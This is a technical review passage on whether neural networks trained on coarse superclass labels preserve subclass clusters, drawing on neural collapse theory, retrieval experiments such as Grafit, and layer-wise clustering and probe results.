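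Yang and colleagues prove that a very simple network can develop separate clusters under one label, even though its loss does not reward this. Their artificial data come from four clusters. Each input is x = μ + ξ, where μ is the centre of its cluster and ξ is random noise. The four centres all have length τ and are orthogonal to one another. Clusters 1 and 2 share the label +1, and clusters 3 and 4 share the label −1.

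The network has one hidden layer, and its output is the sum of the hidden neurons' outputs. A neuron with weights w outputs σ(w·x) for an input x, where σ(z) = z³/3 for small z. Yang and colleagues show that after a suitable amount of training, with high probability, the hidden representations of two inputs from cluster 1 are much closer together than those of an input from cluster 1 and one from cluster 2.

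The training rule shows how this can happen. Let ζ = w·μ be a neuron's alignment with the centre of cluster 1 or cluster 2. The training update is proportional to the slope of σ, which is z², so a neuron that already responds strongly to a cluster changes faster. Ignoring the noise, and treating training as continuous, the alignment grows at the rate

dζ/dt = (τ²/8) ζ².

Suppose a neuron's random starting weights give it an alignment of 0.02 with cluster 1 and 0.01 with cluster 2. By the time the first alignment reaches 0.1, the second is only about 0.017. The ratio between them has grown from 2 to about 6, so the neuron now responds mainly to cluster 1. Other neurons start out more aligned with cluster 2 and come to respond mainly to it.

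The theorem describes an idealised mixed superclass, because cluster centres at right angles have nothing in common. If the two clusters also shared a direction, as natural subclasses presumably would, inputs from both would strengthen a neuron's alignment with it. From equal starting alignments, the neuron's alignment with the shared direction would initially grow twice as fast as its alignment with an equally strong direction specific to one cluster. This fits Nguyen and Kornblith's explanation, but the theorem doesn't cover clusters that share a direction.

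The theorem's conditions are also far from those of a real classifier. In Yang and colleagues' example, a network that takes a million numbers as input would have about 83 training examples and 14 neurons.

Dissimilar subclasses do not always form separate clusters in the last hidden layer of real networks either. When Yang and colleagues merged unrelated pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, they found separate subclasses in ResNet and DenseNet, another convolutional architecture, but not in VGG. The strength of the structure also varied with the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, and with weight decay, which keeps the weights small.

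None of these experiments examines the features themselves. A direct test would be to identify the neurons or directions that a network uses to recognise one subclass, disable them, and measure accuracy on every subclass in its superclass. Accuracy should fall for the whole superclass if the subclasses share features, but mainly for the one subclass if their features are separate.

### Evidence from image retrieval

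If a network trained on natural superclasses learned only the features that subclasses share, its embeddings would contain little information about subclasses. Research on image retrieval can help check whether this happens. A shopper who submits a photograph of a shoe wants to find that particular shoe, but a retailer may only have labels such as "shoe" for training. Xu, Qian and colleagues (2020) argue in *Weakly Supervised Representation Learning with Coarse Labels* that networks trained on such labels often fail to learn fine-grained patterns because the training task does not require them.

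They remedy this by adding an instance objective, which treats every photograph as its own class. The network then has to distinguish each photograph from all the others, including those with the same coarse label. For ImageNet, they use MoCo-v2, an established label-free method, as the instance objective.

Touvron, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2020), in *Grafit*, add a different instance objective. They make T randomly altered copies of a photograph x, for example by cropping it differently, and reward the network for giving the copies similar embeddings:

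L = −(1/(T(T − 1))) Σ cos(q(g(tᵢ(x))), g′(tⱼ(x))),

where the sum covers all pairs of different copies. Here tᵢ is the i-th alteration, g is the network, q is a small additional network, and g′ is a copy of g whose weights follow slowly behind. Unlike Xu and colleagues' objective, this formula contains no term that pushes different photographs apart. In principle, a network could minimise it while giving every dog the same embedding. Any benefit for telling breeds apart must therefore come from how training proceeds.

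Both groups also tested networks trained on coarse labels alone. The table below shows the percentage of images for which nearest neighbours identified the right subclass. The labels-only scores are calculated from the numbers of classes.

| Dataset | Superclasses / subclasses | Labels-only score | No labels | Coarse labels | Coarse labels and instance objective | Fine labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
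| CIFAR-100, Xu and colleagues | 20 / 100 | 20 | 13.6 | 37.1 | 57.0 | 71.8 |
| CIFAR-100, Touvron and colleagues | 20 / 100 | 20 | 54.3 | 71.8 | 76.9 | 82.7 |
| ImageNet, Xu and colleagues | 11 / 1,000 | 1.1 | 42.8 | 21.1 | 51.4 | 66.4 |
| ImageNet, Touvron and colleagues | 127 / 1,000 | 12.7 | 41.7 | 54.7 | 65.0 | 78.0 |
| Products sold on eBay, Xu and colleagues | 12 / 13,160 | about 0.1 | 25.5 | 21.8 | 35.8 | 46.5 |

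In every row, training on coarse labels scores higher than the labels-only score but well below training on fine labels. The embeddings therefore contain some information about subclasses, and adding an instance objective closes part of the gap with fine-label training each time.

Very coarse labels can be worse than none. With 11 ImageNet superclasses, one of which contains 118 dog breeds, coarse labels gave half the accuracy of MoCo-v2, which uses no labels. With 127 superclasses, coarse labels did better than label-free training. On the product dataset, which has only 12 superclasses, coarse labels also did worse than label-free training, but only slightly.

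The two CIFAR-100 rows use the same photographs and superclasses, yet the retrieval score for coarse labels is 37.1% in one and 71.8% in the other. Xu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 for 200 passes through the data and checked only the nearest neighbour. Touvron and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 for 600 passes, altered the training images more heavily, and used a vote among 10 to 30 neighbours. They also quote an earlier result of 54.2% for a ResNet-50 trained on the same coarse labels with a weaker procedure. The training procedure and scoring method can therefore matter as much as the labels, so a single retrieval score is weak evidence about coarse labels in general.

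Xu and colleagues' figures can also be used to test for subclass structure within superclasses, which is closer to the clustering experiments. For the CIFAR-100 network trained on coarse labels, 81.1% of nearest neighbours came from the right superclass and 37.1% from the right subclass. So when the superclass was right, the subclass was also right about 46% of the time, compared with about 20% by chance. The subclasses within these natural superclasses are clearly not arranged at random.

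### Neglected, but not missing

A low retrieval score could mean that the network has discarded the differences between subclasses, or that it has kept them but they have little effect on the distances between embeddings. Linear probes can distinguish these possibilities.

Xu and colleagues fitted a linear classifier with all 1,000 ImageNet labels to the embeddings of the network trained on 11 superclasses. It reached 60.4% accuracy, although nearest neighbours in the same embeddings were right only 21.1% of the time. Touvron and colleagues' experiment with 127 superclasses allows a comparison with training on fine labels:

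| Test on 1,000 ImageNet classes | Trained on 127 coarse labels | Trained on 1,000 fine labels |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 78.1% | 79.3% |
| Nearest neighbours | 54.7% | 78.0% |
| Mean average precision | 22.7% | 51.5% |

Of the three tests, mean average precision comes closest to measuring whether a whole class forms a compact group in the embedding. For each test photograph, the researchers rank all the training photographs by similarity, and the score is high only if photographs of the same fine class fill the top of the ranking. Coarse training barely affected the probe's results, lowered nearest-neighbour accuracy by 23 percentage points, and more than halved mean average precision.

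Networks trained on coarse labels therefore encode more than the features that subclasses share. If they represented "dog" only by fur, a muzzle and other features common to all breeds, a linear probe could not identify breeds nearly as well as it can in a network trained on breed labels. The differences between subclasses can be called "neglected" if that means small or scattered, but not if it means missing.

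A linear probe's success with real subclasses probably reflects the way the network arranges the images, rather than an ability to find a boundary around almost any set of images, because a probe could hardly learn arbitrary divisions. Touvron and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the 20 superclasses of CIFAR-100, divided the images of each superclass into two random halves, and fitted a linear classifier to the 40 resulting labels. Averaged over ten such divisions, the classifier was right for 53.7% of the images it had been fitted to. Someone who knew the superclass and guessed the half would be right 50% of the time.

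Touvron and colleagues also used principal component analysis to study how the embeddings spread out. This method finds the direction in which the embeddings vary most, then the direction that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. When they plotted the variation explained by the leading directions, the curve bent at about 20 directions for a network trained on 20 superclasses and at about 100 for one trained on 100 classes. The labels thus determine how many directions account for most of the variation.

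This helps explain why probes and neighbours give different results. Differences between subclasses that lie outside the leading directions are small, so they contribute little to the distance between two embeddings. A linear probe can recover these differences by giving weak directions large weights. Ward linkage clustering cannot do this because it uses the distances without reweighting the directions. A network can therefore contain nearly all the information needed to tell dog breeds apart and still produce poor clusters of them.

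Training can give more images a nearest neighbour of the right subclass while leaving the subclasses almost as scattered. When Touvron and colleagues added the instance objective to ordinary coarse-label training on ImageNet, nearest-neighbour accuracy rose from 54.7% to 65.0%, but mean average precision rose only from 22.7% to 26.0%. It rose further, to 39.4%, when they also replaced the usual classification loss with one that favours placing images near others with the same coarse label.

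### From kingdoms to species

Each of the retrieval experiments above used a single level of coarse labels. iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of living things, has seven levels, from kingdom down to species. Touvron and colleagues trained a separate network on each level of the 2018 version and tested how well nearest neighbours identified species:

| Training labels | Number of labels | Labels-only score for species | Species accuracy |
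|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained network) | – | – | 0.3% |
| Kingdom | 6 | 0.07% | 6.3% |
| Phylum | 25 | 0.3% | 11.5% |
| Class | 57 | 0.7% | 13.6% |
| Order | 272 | 3.3% | 31.2% |
| Family | 1,118 | 13.7% | 51.3% |
| Genus | 4,401 | 54.1% | 61.6% |
| Species | 8,142 | 100% | 60.2% |

The first two rows help answer whether training creates subclass structure or only preserves what was already visible in the images, which the clustering experiments leave open. Training on six kingdoms raised species accuracy to only 6.3%, but that was about twenty times the accuracy of an untrained network. Better separation of the kingdoms explains little of this gain, since kingdom accuracy rose only from 70.9% to 97.6%. The network must have learned features that also help distinguish thousands of species.

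Species accuracy then rises with almost every finer set of labels, and genus labels give slightly higher accuracy than species labels. The genus result is less surprising given that the dataset averages fewer than two species per genus. A network that identified every genus correctly and guessed the species would already score 54.1%.

The 2019 version of iNaturalist is a better test of narrow natural superclasses, because it has 1,010 species in only 72 genera, about 14 per genus. A network trained on genus labels identified the genus of 94.8% of photographs and the species of 42.4%. The labels-only score is about 7%, so the embeddings contained considerable information about species that the labels did not supply. Species of the same genus often look very similar, and this network separated them much less well than one trained on species labels, which identified the species of 75.0% of photographs.

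In these results, nearest neighbours beat chance by a wide margin even for closely related subclasses, so training on natural superclasses does not necessarily erase the differences between their subclasses. Touvron and colleagues did not test whether the subclasses also form clusters in these plain coarse-label networks, which is a stricter requirement.

### Building the clusters into training

Recent work on learning fine categories from coarse labels mostly tries to create the separation between subclasses that coarse labels fail to produce. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Separable Fine-Grained Representation via Dendrogram Construction from Coarse Labels*, make clustering part of training. Their method divides each superclass into many small clusters, gradually merges similar ones into a tree, and uses the clusters in the tree as provisional labels. The network learns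 to bring images in the same cluster together and push different clusters apart. The method doesn't need the number of subclasses in advance.

On CIFAR-100, the nearest neighbour had the right subclass for 73.8% of images, according to the paper's supplement, and for 83.7% when Shi and colleagues used a larger Vision Transformer. Some clusters were finer than the dataset's own classes. For example, the method grouped ladybugs separately within the "beetle" class. This supports Nguyen and Kornblith's decision to allow more clusters than there are labelled subclasses.

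These scores cannot be compared directly with those of networks trained on coarse labels alone. Shi and colleagues started from networks already trained on ImageNet, so the networks had not learned only from the coarse labels. The starting point can greatly affect performance. FALCON, a rival method that learns how fine classes map onto coarse ones, normally starts from a network trained without labels on the same dataset, and it performed worse when Shi and colleagues started it from an ImageNet network instead. Every method in the supplement's comparisons also adds another training objective to the coarse labels, so the comparisons do not isolate the effect of the coarse labels.

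Separating subclasses is difficult even for methods designed to do it. On the 2019 version of iNaturalist, Shi and colleagues' method used a vote of the five nearest neighbours to identify the species correctly in 44.6% of images after training on genus labels, and in 62.9% after training on species labels. Grafit scored 42.0% and 59.3% on the same test.

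## Why does the pull towards one point per class not erase the subclasses?

The retrieval experiments suggest that networks trained on coarse labels keep many of the differences between subclasses, but research on the end of training seems to imply that they should not. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) studied the terminal phase of training, which begins once a network classifies every training image correctly. The loss can still fall in this phase because it depends on the probability of the correct label, which can always move closer to 1. Across three architectures and seven datasets, the penultimate embeddings of training images with the same label moved towards a single point, a process called neural collapse. If this collapse were complete, a network trained on the label "dog" would give every dog in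 its training set the same embedding, and no clustering algorithm could tell the breeds apart.

### How researchers measure collapse

Neural collapse consists of four linked regularities. The one that threatens subclasses is NC1, the disappearance of variation within each class. Its measure compares two covariance matrices, which are tables that record how much the embeddings vary in each direction. Write h for the embedding of a training image, μ_c for the mean embedding of class c, μ_G for the overall mean and C for the number of classes. The within-class and between-class covariances are

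Σ_W = average over classes, and over the images in each class, of (h − μ_c)(h − μ_c)ᵀ

Σ_B = (1/C) Σ_c (μ_c − μ_G)(μ_c − μ_G)ᵀ,

and the measure is

NC1 = (1/C) Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†).

Here Σ_B† is the pseudo-inverse of Σ_B, so multiplying by it is the matrix version of dividing by Σ_B. Tr adds up the diagonal entries of the result. If each embedding were a single number, NC1 would be the variance within classes divided by the variance between class means, then divided by C.

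With longer embeddings, the formula counts variation only along directions in which the class means differ. Five class means can differ along at most four independent directions, while a ResNet-18 embedding has 512. NC1 therefore leaves out the other 508, and two subclasses could be far apart along any of them without raising it. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran, 2022) uses a simpler ratio that covers every direction. This ratio is the average squared distance between an embedding and its class mean, divided by the average squared distance between a class mean and the overall mean.

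Under NC2, the class means become evenly spaced. They all lie the same distance from their common centre, and with C classes, the angle between any two, measured from that centre, has a cosine of −1/(C − 1). Two classes end up opposite each other, three form an equilateral triangle and four a regular tetrahedron. With ten classes, every angle is about 96°, so "cat" is as far from "dog" as it is from "truck". The other two regularities are that the final classifier's weights line up with the class means, and that the classifier comes to pick the class whose mean is nearest.

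### A theory without images

Most theoretical explanations of neural collapse use the unconstrained features model. A large network can place its training images almost anywhere in embedding space, so the model drops the network and lets each embedding move freely. As Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Diagonalizing the Softmax*, write it, the loss is

L = Σ log(1 + Σ_{c′≠c} exp(s_{c′} − s_c)), with s = Wh,

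where the outer sum covers all training images and c is the label of each. This is the usual classification loss in a different form. It contains the classifier weights W, the embeddings and the labels, but no pixels.

Such a model includes a small penalty on the length of each embedding, such as λ‖h‖². This is the counterpart of weight decay, which most training procedures use to keep a network's weights small. For any given W, the loss on one embedding plus this penalty is a bowl-shaped function with exactly one lowest point, and the position of that point depends only on the label. The model collapses because training moves the embeddings of a beagle and a poodle that share the label "dog" to the same point. The classes are evenly spaced for a similar reason, because nothing in the model makes one pair of labels more alike than another.

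Without the penalty, the embeddings grow for ever, which makes the argument harder. Garrod and colleagues proved that, from a special family of starting points, training on the usual loss always ends in neural collapse. They also found that, from an unfavourable start, the embeddings can stay near some other arrangement for an arbitrarily long time before they collapse.

Sakamoto and Sato (2025), in *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence*, object that the model cannot reflect any property of the input data. Its defenders can point to a 2021 experiment, cited by Yang and colleagues, in which Zhihui Zhu and colleagues trained networks on random labels and still observed collapse. Training on labels can evidently cause collapse even when nothing in the images favors it.

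However, in a real network a single set of weights produces all the embeddings. Two photographs of beagles activate many of the same filters, so a training step that moves one embedding tends to move the other similarly. Real training also stops while some variation within each class remains. The unconstrained features model predicts that this variation will eventually vanish, but not which images will be close together before then.

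### Nearly collapsed embeddings can still form clusters

A small amount of variation can hold a lot of structure, as a one-dimensional example shows. Suppose two superclasses have their centres at +10 and −10. The first has two subclasses centred at 10.1 and 9.9, and the second has two centred at −9.9 and −10.1. Images scatter around their subclass centre with a standard deviation of 0.02.

The variance within a superclass is 0.1² + 0.02² = 0.0104, about one ten-thousandth of the variance between the superclass centres, which is 10² = 100. On a plot of both superclasses, each would look like a single dot. But the subclass centres are 0.2 apart, which is ten times the standard deviation within a subclass, so a boundary halfway between them would put only about one image in 3.5 million on the wrong side.

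The first row of the table below is this example. The other two change only the arrangement inside each superclass.

| Subclass centres, relative to superclass centre | Standard deviation around each centre | Within-class variance ÷ between-class variance | Gap between subclasses, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.1 | 0.02 | 0.0001 | 10 |
| ±0.001 | 0.0002 | 0.00000001 | 10 |
| both at 0 | 0.102 | 0.0001 | 0 |

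In the second row, everything inside each superclass has shrunk by a factor of 100. This makes the ratio 10,000 times smaller, but the subclasses are just as easy to separate, because an algorithm that works within one superclass is unaffected by the overall scale. The third row has the same ratio as the first but no subclass structure. So a small NC1 doesn't show whether subclass clusters exist. Only a value of exactly zero would rule them out, and only in the directions that NC1 counts.

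### Ten classes under five labels

Yang and colleagues tested which of these possibilities describes a real network. In the experiment from the start of this report, which they call Coarse CIFAR-10, they numbered the ten classes from 0 to 9 and merged each pair whose numbers differ by five. This paired airplanes with dogs, automobiles with frogs, birds with horses, cats with ships, and deer with trucks, so four of the five superclasses combine an animal with a vehicle.

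They trained a ResNet-18 on the five labels for about 350 passes through the data, well past the point where it classified every training image correctly. For the five superclasses, both NC1 and the measure of even spacing followed the pattern Papyan and colleagues had found, so the network had collapsed by the standard criteria.

Yang and colleagues then returned to the ten original classes and calculated the average squared distance between every two of them:

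D_ij = average of ‖h − h′‖² over all pairs with h from class i and h′ from class j.

They displayed the ten-by-ten table as a heatmap, with darker squares for smaller distances. If the labels alone determined the embeddings, an airplane would be as close to a dog as to another airplane. The heatmap would then have three equally dark diagonal lines, a central one where each class is compared with itself and one on either side where it is compared with its partner. If the images alone determined the embeddings, only the central line would be dark.

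The result was in between. The central line appeared first and the two outer lines later, so the network grouped the images by their ten original classes before it drew the partners together. At the end of training, all three lines were dark, but the central one was clearly the darkest. t-SNE plots of each superclass showed two well-separated groups, one per original class.

Collapse describes the limit of endless training, so the subclasses might have needed longer to merge. Yang and colleagues therefore extended training to 1,000 passes. The difference in the heatmap persisted, and airplanes and dogs still formed separate groups in the t-SNE plot. The subclasses might still merge with more training, but few people train a classifier on CIFAR-10 for nearly that long.

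The pattern also appeared when the researchers paired the classes at random and when they replaced the ResNet-18 with a DenseNet-121.

### How much does the 93% result show?

To measure how well the original classes had survived, Yang and colleagues used what they call a cluster-and-linear-probe test:

1. Take the embeddings of the training images in one superclass and compress them to two dimensions with t-SNE.
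2. Run k-means on the result and ask for two clusters.
3. Do the same for the other superclasses, which gives ten reconstructed labels.
4. Fit a linear classifier to the original, uncompressed embeddings, using the reconstructed labels.
5. Measure its accuracy on the real ten-class test set.

The clusters have no labels, so the researchers tried every way of matching them to the ten classes and kept the best score, which is the figure of over 93% given earlier. A linear classifier fitted with the true labels did about equally well.

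Chance accuracy on this test is about 50%, not 10%. The network assigns nearly every image to the correct superclass, so k-means would get about half the images right even if it divided each superclass at random. The actual accuracy is still far above that.

t-SNE may explain part of this result, since it keeps near neighbours together but can exaggerate the gaps between groups. This makes the groups much easier to separate with k-means. UMAP similarly helped the algorithms that Lowe and colleagues tested. The test therefore shows that the neighbourhoods in the embedding follow the original classes, which is weaker evidence than a good result from k-means or Ward linkage on the embeddings themselves would be.

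K-means also received the correct number of clusters. The subclasses were all the same size, with 5,000 training images each, which suits an algorithm that tends to divide data evenly. Someone searching a real dataset for hidden subclasses would have neither advantage.

The accuracy measures the clusters only indirectly. A linear classifier can average out scattered mistakes in its training labels, so 93% accuracy does not require 93% purity. The score also shows that a boundary between clusters, which were found using only training images, separates new images too. But the new images might be spread continuously across that boundary, like the rectangle of beagles and poodles.

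Finally, dogs and airplanes are easy to tell apart, so coarse CIFAR-10 is close to a best case. In CIFAR-100's natural superclasses, as the previous section described, some subclasses separated while others stayed mixed. The 93% figure is therefore little evidence that a network would separate breeds of dog. But the result does show that a network can meet the usual criteria for neural collapse and still keep enough structure within each superclass to recover classes it was never taught.

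### Twenty labels for ten classes

Yang and colleagues also tried the opposite change. For Fine CIFAR-10, they randomly split each class in half and gave each half its own label, for 20 labels in all. No visible feature distinguishes one half of the cats from the other, so the network can fit these labels only by memorising individual photographs.

Early in training, the embeddings moved towards ten clusters, not 20. The two halves of each class later separated, as their labels required, but at the end of training they were still closer to each other than to the other classes. This conflicts with the prediction that all 190 pairs of labels would be equally far apart. The images therefore affected the distances between labels as well as the arrangement of embeddings within each label.

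In both experiments, the visual groups appeared early and the labels reshaped them later. This may be because features such as wheels or fur help classify thousands of images at once, so learning them reduces the loss quickly, while separating two random sets of cats takes many small adjustments. In Coarse CIFAR-10, the labels never require the network to undo the early grouping.

### Training settings and the exception of VGG

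Yang and colleagues tested how learning rate and weight decay affect the subclass structure by training on Coarse CIFAR-10 with every pairing of three learning rates (0.1, 0.01 and 0.001) and three weight decays (0.005, 0.0005 and 0.00005). Six of the nine combinations reached exactly zero training error, and two more, both with the lowest learning rate, came within half a percentage point. Only the combination of the highest learning rate and the strongest weight decay failed to fit the training images closely. Some settings produced clearer subclasses than others, but the researchers left the reasons to future work.

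Sakamoto and Sato proved, for a simplified deep network, that collapse can come long after the network fits its training set, and that the length of the delay depends on weight decay. Two networks with zero training error can therefore be at very different stages of collapse. This could explain part of the variation, although nobody has tested it on Coarse CIFAR-10.

VGG is a more serious exception. When Yang and colleagues trained a VGG network on the same five labels, the three dark lines appeared at almost the same time and stayed almost equally dark. The network never seemed to separate the original classes, even early in training, and the researchers could not say why.

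But the heatmap may miss some structure because it averages over all directions. If the embeddings in the first row of the table above had 512 dimensions, with the same scatter of 0.02 in each, the average squared distance would be 0.41 between two images of the same subclass and 0.45 between images of different subclasses. The lines in a heatmap would look almost the same, yet the subclasses would be ten standard deviations apart in one direction, and k-means could find them.

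Other results also make it hard to conclude that VGG networks simply collapse more completely. Hui and colleagues measured a smaller VGG network on CIFAR-10 and found that the variation within classes did not become negligible, even for training images. Nguyen and Kornblith found that VGG-16 separated the subclasses of shuffled superclasses much better than those of natural ones, although it did so better at some layers than others. They used larger photographs and clustered images the network had not trained on, so the two studies do not directly contradict each other.

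### What the theorem about four clusters proves

In Yang and colleagues' theorem, a network with one hidden layer learns from four Gaussian clusters, two under each label, and a neuron that starts out slightly more aligned with one cluster comes to specialise in it. The proof has to rule out the possibility that neurons instead respond to the random noise in individual examples, which would make inputs from the same cluster scatter.

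A neuron aligns with the cluster centre faster than with the noise in any one example because all the examples in the cluster, a quarter of the training examples, push it towards the centre, whereas only one example pushes it towards any particular pattern of noise. If a neuron currently responds to an example with strength z, its alignment with the centre grows at a rate of about (τ²/8)z², while its alignment with the noise in that example grows at about (κ²d/2n)z². Here τ is the length of each cluster centre, κ is the standard deviation of the noise in each input value, d is the number of values in each input, and n is the number of training examples. In the researchers' example, with a million values per input and about 83 training examples, the alignment with the centre grows about 36 times as fast.

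Inputs from the same cluster therefore end up with similar representations. The proof that the two clusters stay apart relies on neurons whose random starting weights align positively with cluster 1 and negatively with cluster 2. With high probability, at least one in eight neurons starts this way, and these neurons respond strongly to one cluster and weakly to the other.

Besides cluster centres of equal length at right angles to one another, the theorem needs several assumptions:

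- The clusters are the same size.
- There are far fewer training examples than the cube root of the number of input values.
- Only the first layer of weights trains, from small random values. The output weights are fixed at 1.
- The loss is −yf(x)/2, where y is the label (+1 or −1) and f(x) is the output.
- The noise vectors are much shorter than the cluster centres.

To illustrate these conditions, the researchers give a formula for each quantity in terms of d, but the last condition then holds only for enormous inputs. With a million input values, the noise is still about 76% as long as the centres. The full version of the theorem requires the noise to be at most 1/64 as long, which under these formulas would take more than 10⁹⁰ input values. The example shows that the conditions are compatible in principle, but it doesn't show that any actual network would meet them.

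The theorem also does not cover the terminal phase. It applies only to a limited number of training steps, while the neurons' responses are still small, and with this loss the network never approaches a minimum. It is therefore a theory of how subclass clusters can form early in training, and why they survive hundreds of further passes remains unproved.

Yang and colleagues also trained a small network on simulated data consisting of eight Gaussian clusters of 500 examples each, merged in pairs to form superclasses. To measure subclass structure, they divided the average squared distance between the two subclasses of a superclass by the average within a subclass. A ratio of 1 means no subclass structure. The ratio rose with the number of input values and hidden neurons, but weight decay did not affect it. When they gave half the superclasses two similar clusters and half two dissimilar ones,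 the structure appeared only if the clusters were different enough. This agrees with the comparison of natural and mixed superclasses. Because the researchers controlled the similarity directly, the result does not depend on anyone's choice of which classes belong together.

### Training images and new images

All the evidence of collapse so far comes from images the network trained on. The clustering experiments on BREEDS used new images, for which collapse may be much weaker.

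Hui and colleagues measured within-class variation for both training and test images. They trained ResNets, DenseNets and VGG networks on five standard datasets for 80,000 steps each, until the training loss was close to zero. The variation usually became very small for training images, although less so on the harder datasets. For test images, it did not become negligible in any combination of network and dataset. They also checked for a weaker form of collapse, in which every test image would land on one of the class points but not necessarily the right one, and did not find it.

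They point out that complete collapse on new images would destroy all information about subclasses. Suppose a network learns to sort CIFAR-10 into two superclasses of five classes each and places every new image on one of two points. No classifier that uses these embeddings could exceed 20% accuracy on the ten original classes, since it would have to guess among five. Coarse CIFAR-10 groups the classes into five pairs, so the limit there would be 50%. Yang and colleagues' 93% therefore shows that their network had not collapsed on test images.

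Other researchers have reported that collapse does extend to new images. In AIhub's interview *Investigating neural collapse in deep classification networks* (2022), the researchers who discovered collapse said they also observe it on test data, but at a much slower rate. Yang and colleagues cite 2021 work by Galanti, György and Hutter, who found that collapse carries over to test images and even to new classes.

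Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Hui and colleagues call it collapse only if the variation disappears as training continues on a training set of fixed size, and they argue that Galanti and colleagues' results do not meet this standard. Nobody disputes that the variation can shrink. In Hui and colleagues' experiments, larger training sets left less variation among test images but more among training images by the end of training, so collapse on test images can increase while collapse on training images decreases.

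Long training may remove some of what a network encodes about subclasses, even when collapse is only partial. Hui and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on images of four kinds of vehicle and four kinds of animal, labelled only as "vehicle" or "animal", and saved copies of the network during training. They then retrained each copy to recognise all eight kinds. Copies that had collapsed further reached lower accuracy, and a similar experiment that divided handwritten digits into odd and even gave the same result. But the researchers retrained every layer, so the loss of accuracy could have come from changes in earlier layers, or from collapsed networks being harder to retrain.

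### Variation within classes at ImageNet scale

Networks can reach almost zero loss on CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits, which are small, easy datasets. On ImageNet, collapse is much less complete. In *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) divide the spread of each class (the typical distance between an embedding and its class mean) by the length of that mean. The average ratio for ImageNet, from a 2024 study by Cui and colleagues, is about 0.33. When Zhu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on handwritten digits with the same procedure, the ratio was 0.00075, more than 400 times smaller. These ratios use distances instead of variances, so they are not values of NC1.

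The original experiments already showed signs of this. Zhu and colleagues point out that in Papyan and colleagues' results, the ratio of within-class to between-class variance was around one ten-thousandth for handwritten digits, about the same as in the numerical example above. The ratio was greater than 1 for a subset of ImageNet with 600 images per class.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the difficulty of the task, which has more classes and more varied images. Ordinary training also hinders collapse. People usually stop training when accuracy on held-out images stops improving, long before the end of a terminal phase. They also randomly crop, flip and otherwise alter the training images, which adds variation within every class. Papyan and colleagues trained without such alterations.

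Images in a class can vary without forming subclasses, as the third row of the table showed. Zhu and colleagues found that classes with low accuracy tend to be more spread out, but did not check whether the spread reflects distinct groups of images or photographs that are hard to recognise. Their results do suggest that complete collapse would not be ideal even for the labelled task. They added a term to the loss that pulls embeddings of the same class together but allows a certain distance between them. This raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 1.4 percentage points. When they removed the allowance, so that the term pulled all the way to a single point, the gain was only 0.7 points.

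This also affects how to interpret the weak clusters that Nguyen and Kornblith found in natural superclasses. They trained their networks on ImageNet photographs and clustered images that the networks had not seen. Both choices make complete collapse unlikely. Touvron and colleagues' linear probes are further evidence against it, since they identified ImageNet's fine classes almost as well after coarse training as after fine training. The embeddings of four kinds of bear probably still vary considerably, but the low clustering scores suggest that most of this variation reflects something other than species, such as pose, background or the size of the animal in the picture.

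## Where in the network are unlabelled subclasses easiest to recover?

The VGG-16 purities of 0.36 to 0.38 on natural superclasses came from the penultimate layer, but another layer in that network separates subclasses better. Nguyen and Kornblith also clustered embeddings from many other layers of networks trained only on superclass labels. They used the outputs that follow a shortcut connection in ResNet-50, and all the convolutional layers and the two fully connected layers before the output in VGG-16. They also fitted linear probes at the same layers, using the subclass labels.

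In ResNet-50, AMI and purity rose overall from the first layers to the last, for both natural and shuffled superclasses. Probe accuracy rose almost steadily, but the clustering scores varied noticeably even among layers of the same residual block. Three training runs produced very similar AMI curves, so their dips are probably not due to chance in a single run.

Alain and Bengio report a similar probe curve for a ResNet-50 trained on the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The probes' error was 94% after the first of 16 residual blocks, 76% after the seventh, 51% after the thirteenth and 31% after the last. It rose only once, from 76% to 77% between the seventh and eighth blocks. These probes predicted the classes the network was trained on, whereas Nguyen and Kornblith's predicted subclasses for which the network had no labels. In both cases, accuracy rose almost steadily with depth.

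### Readable without being clustered

A small example shows how clustering can get worse from one layer to the next while probe accuracy stays the same. Suppose an embedding has two numbers. The first is 0 for a beagle and 3 for a poodle, and the second is 0 if the dog looks small in the picture and 1 if it looks large. Four photographs, one of each combination, lie at (0, 0), (0, 1), (3, 0) and (3, 1). Ward linkage merges whichever clusters add least to the within-cluster sum of squares. Merging two photographs of the same breed adds ½ × 1² = 0.5, while merging two of the same apparent size adds ½ × 3² = 4.5, so the algorithm groups the photographs by breed.

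Now suppose the next residual block adds five times the second number to itself, which moves the photographs to (0, 0), (0, 6), (3, 0) and (3, 6). Merging two photographs of the same breed adds 18 to the within-cluster sum of squares, while merging two of the same apparent size still adds 4.5. The algorithm therefore puts the small dogs in one cluster and the large dogs in the other, and purity falls from 1 to 0.5. A probe that checks whether the first number exceeds 1.5 identifies the breed in every photograph correctly both before and after the block. If a later block stretches the first number in the same way, the breed clusters return.

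The same holds for any layer that multiplies the embedding h by an invertible matrix A. A probe with weights w on the old embedding has an exact counterpart on the new one, because

w·h = (A⁻ᵀw)·(Ah).

However, the distance between two embeddings a and b changes from ‖a − b‖ to ‖A(a − b)‖. Unless A only rotates, reflects or uniformly scales the space, some differences between images grow relative to others. Real layers also contain non-linear steps, which can change what a probe can recover.

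*Clustering Properties of Self-Supervised Learning* (Weng, An and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar case in networks trained without labels. During training, a small extra network called a projector follows the main network. The projector's first hidden layer is a single linear layer away from the main network's output. On CIFAR-100, probes did almost equally well on that hidden layer and on the main network's output, but the images formed noticeably worse clusters in the hidden layer.

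Nearest neighbours can also improve before clusters appear. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) follows 90,000 photographs from 300 ImageNet classes through a ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet labels. The clustering method detects density peaks, regions where images are packed more densely than in the surrounding area.

| Layer | Share of 30 nearest neighbours from the same class | ARI of clusters with the classes |
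|---|---|---|
| 145 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| 148 | 0.5 | 0.12 |
| 151 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
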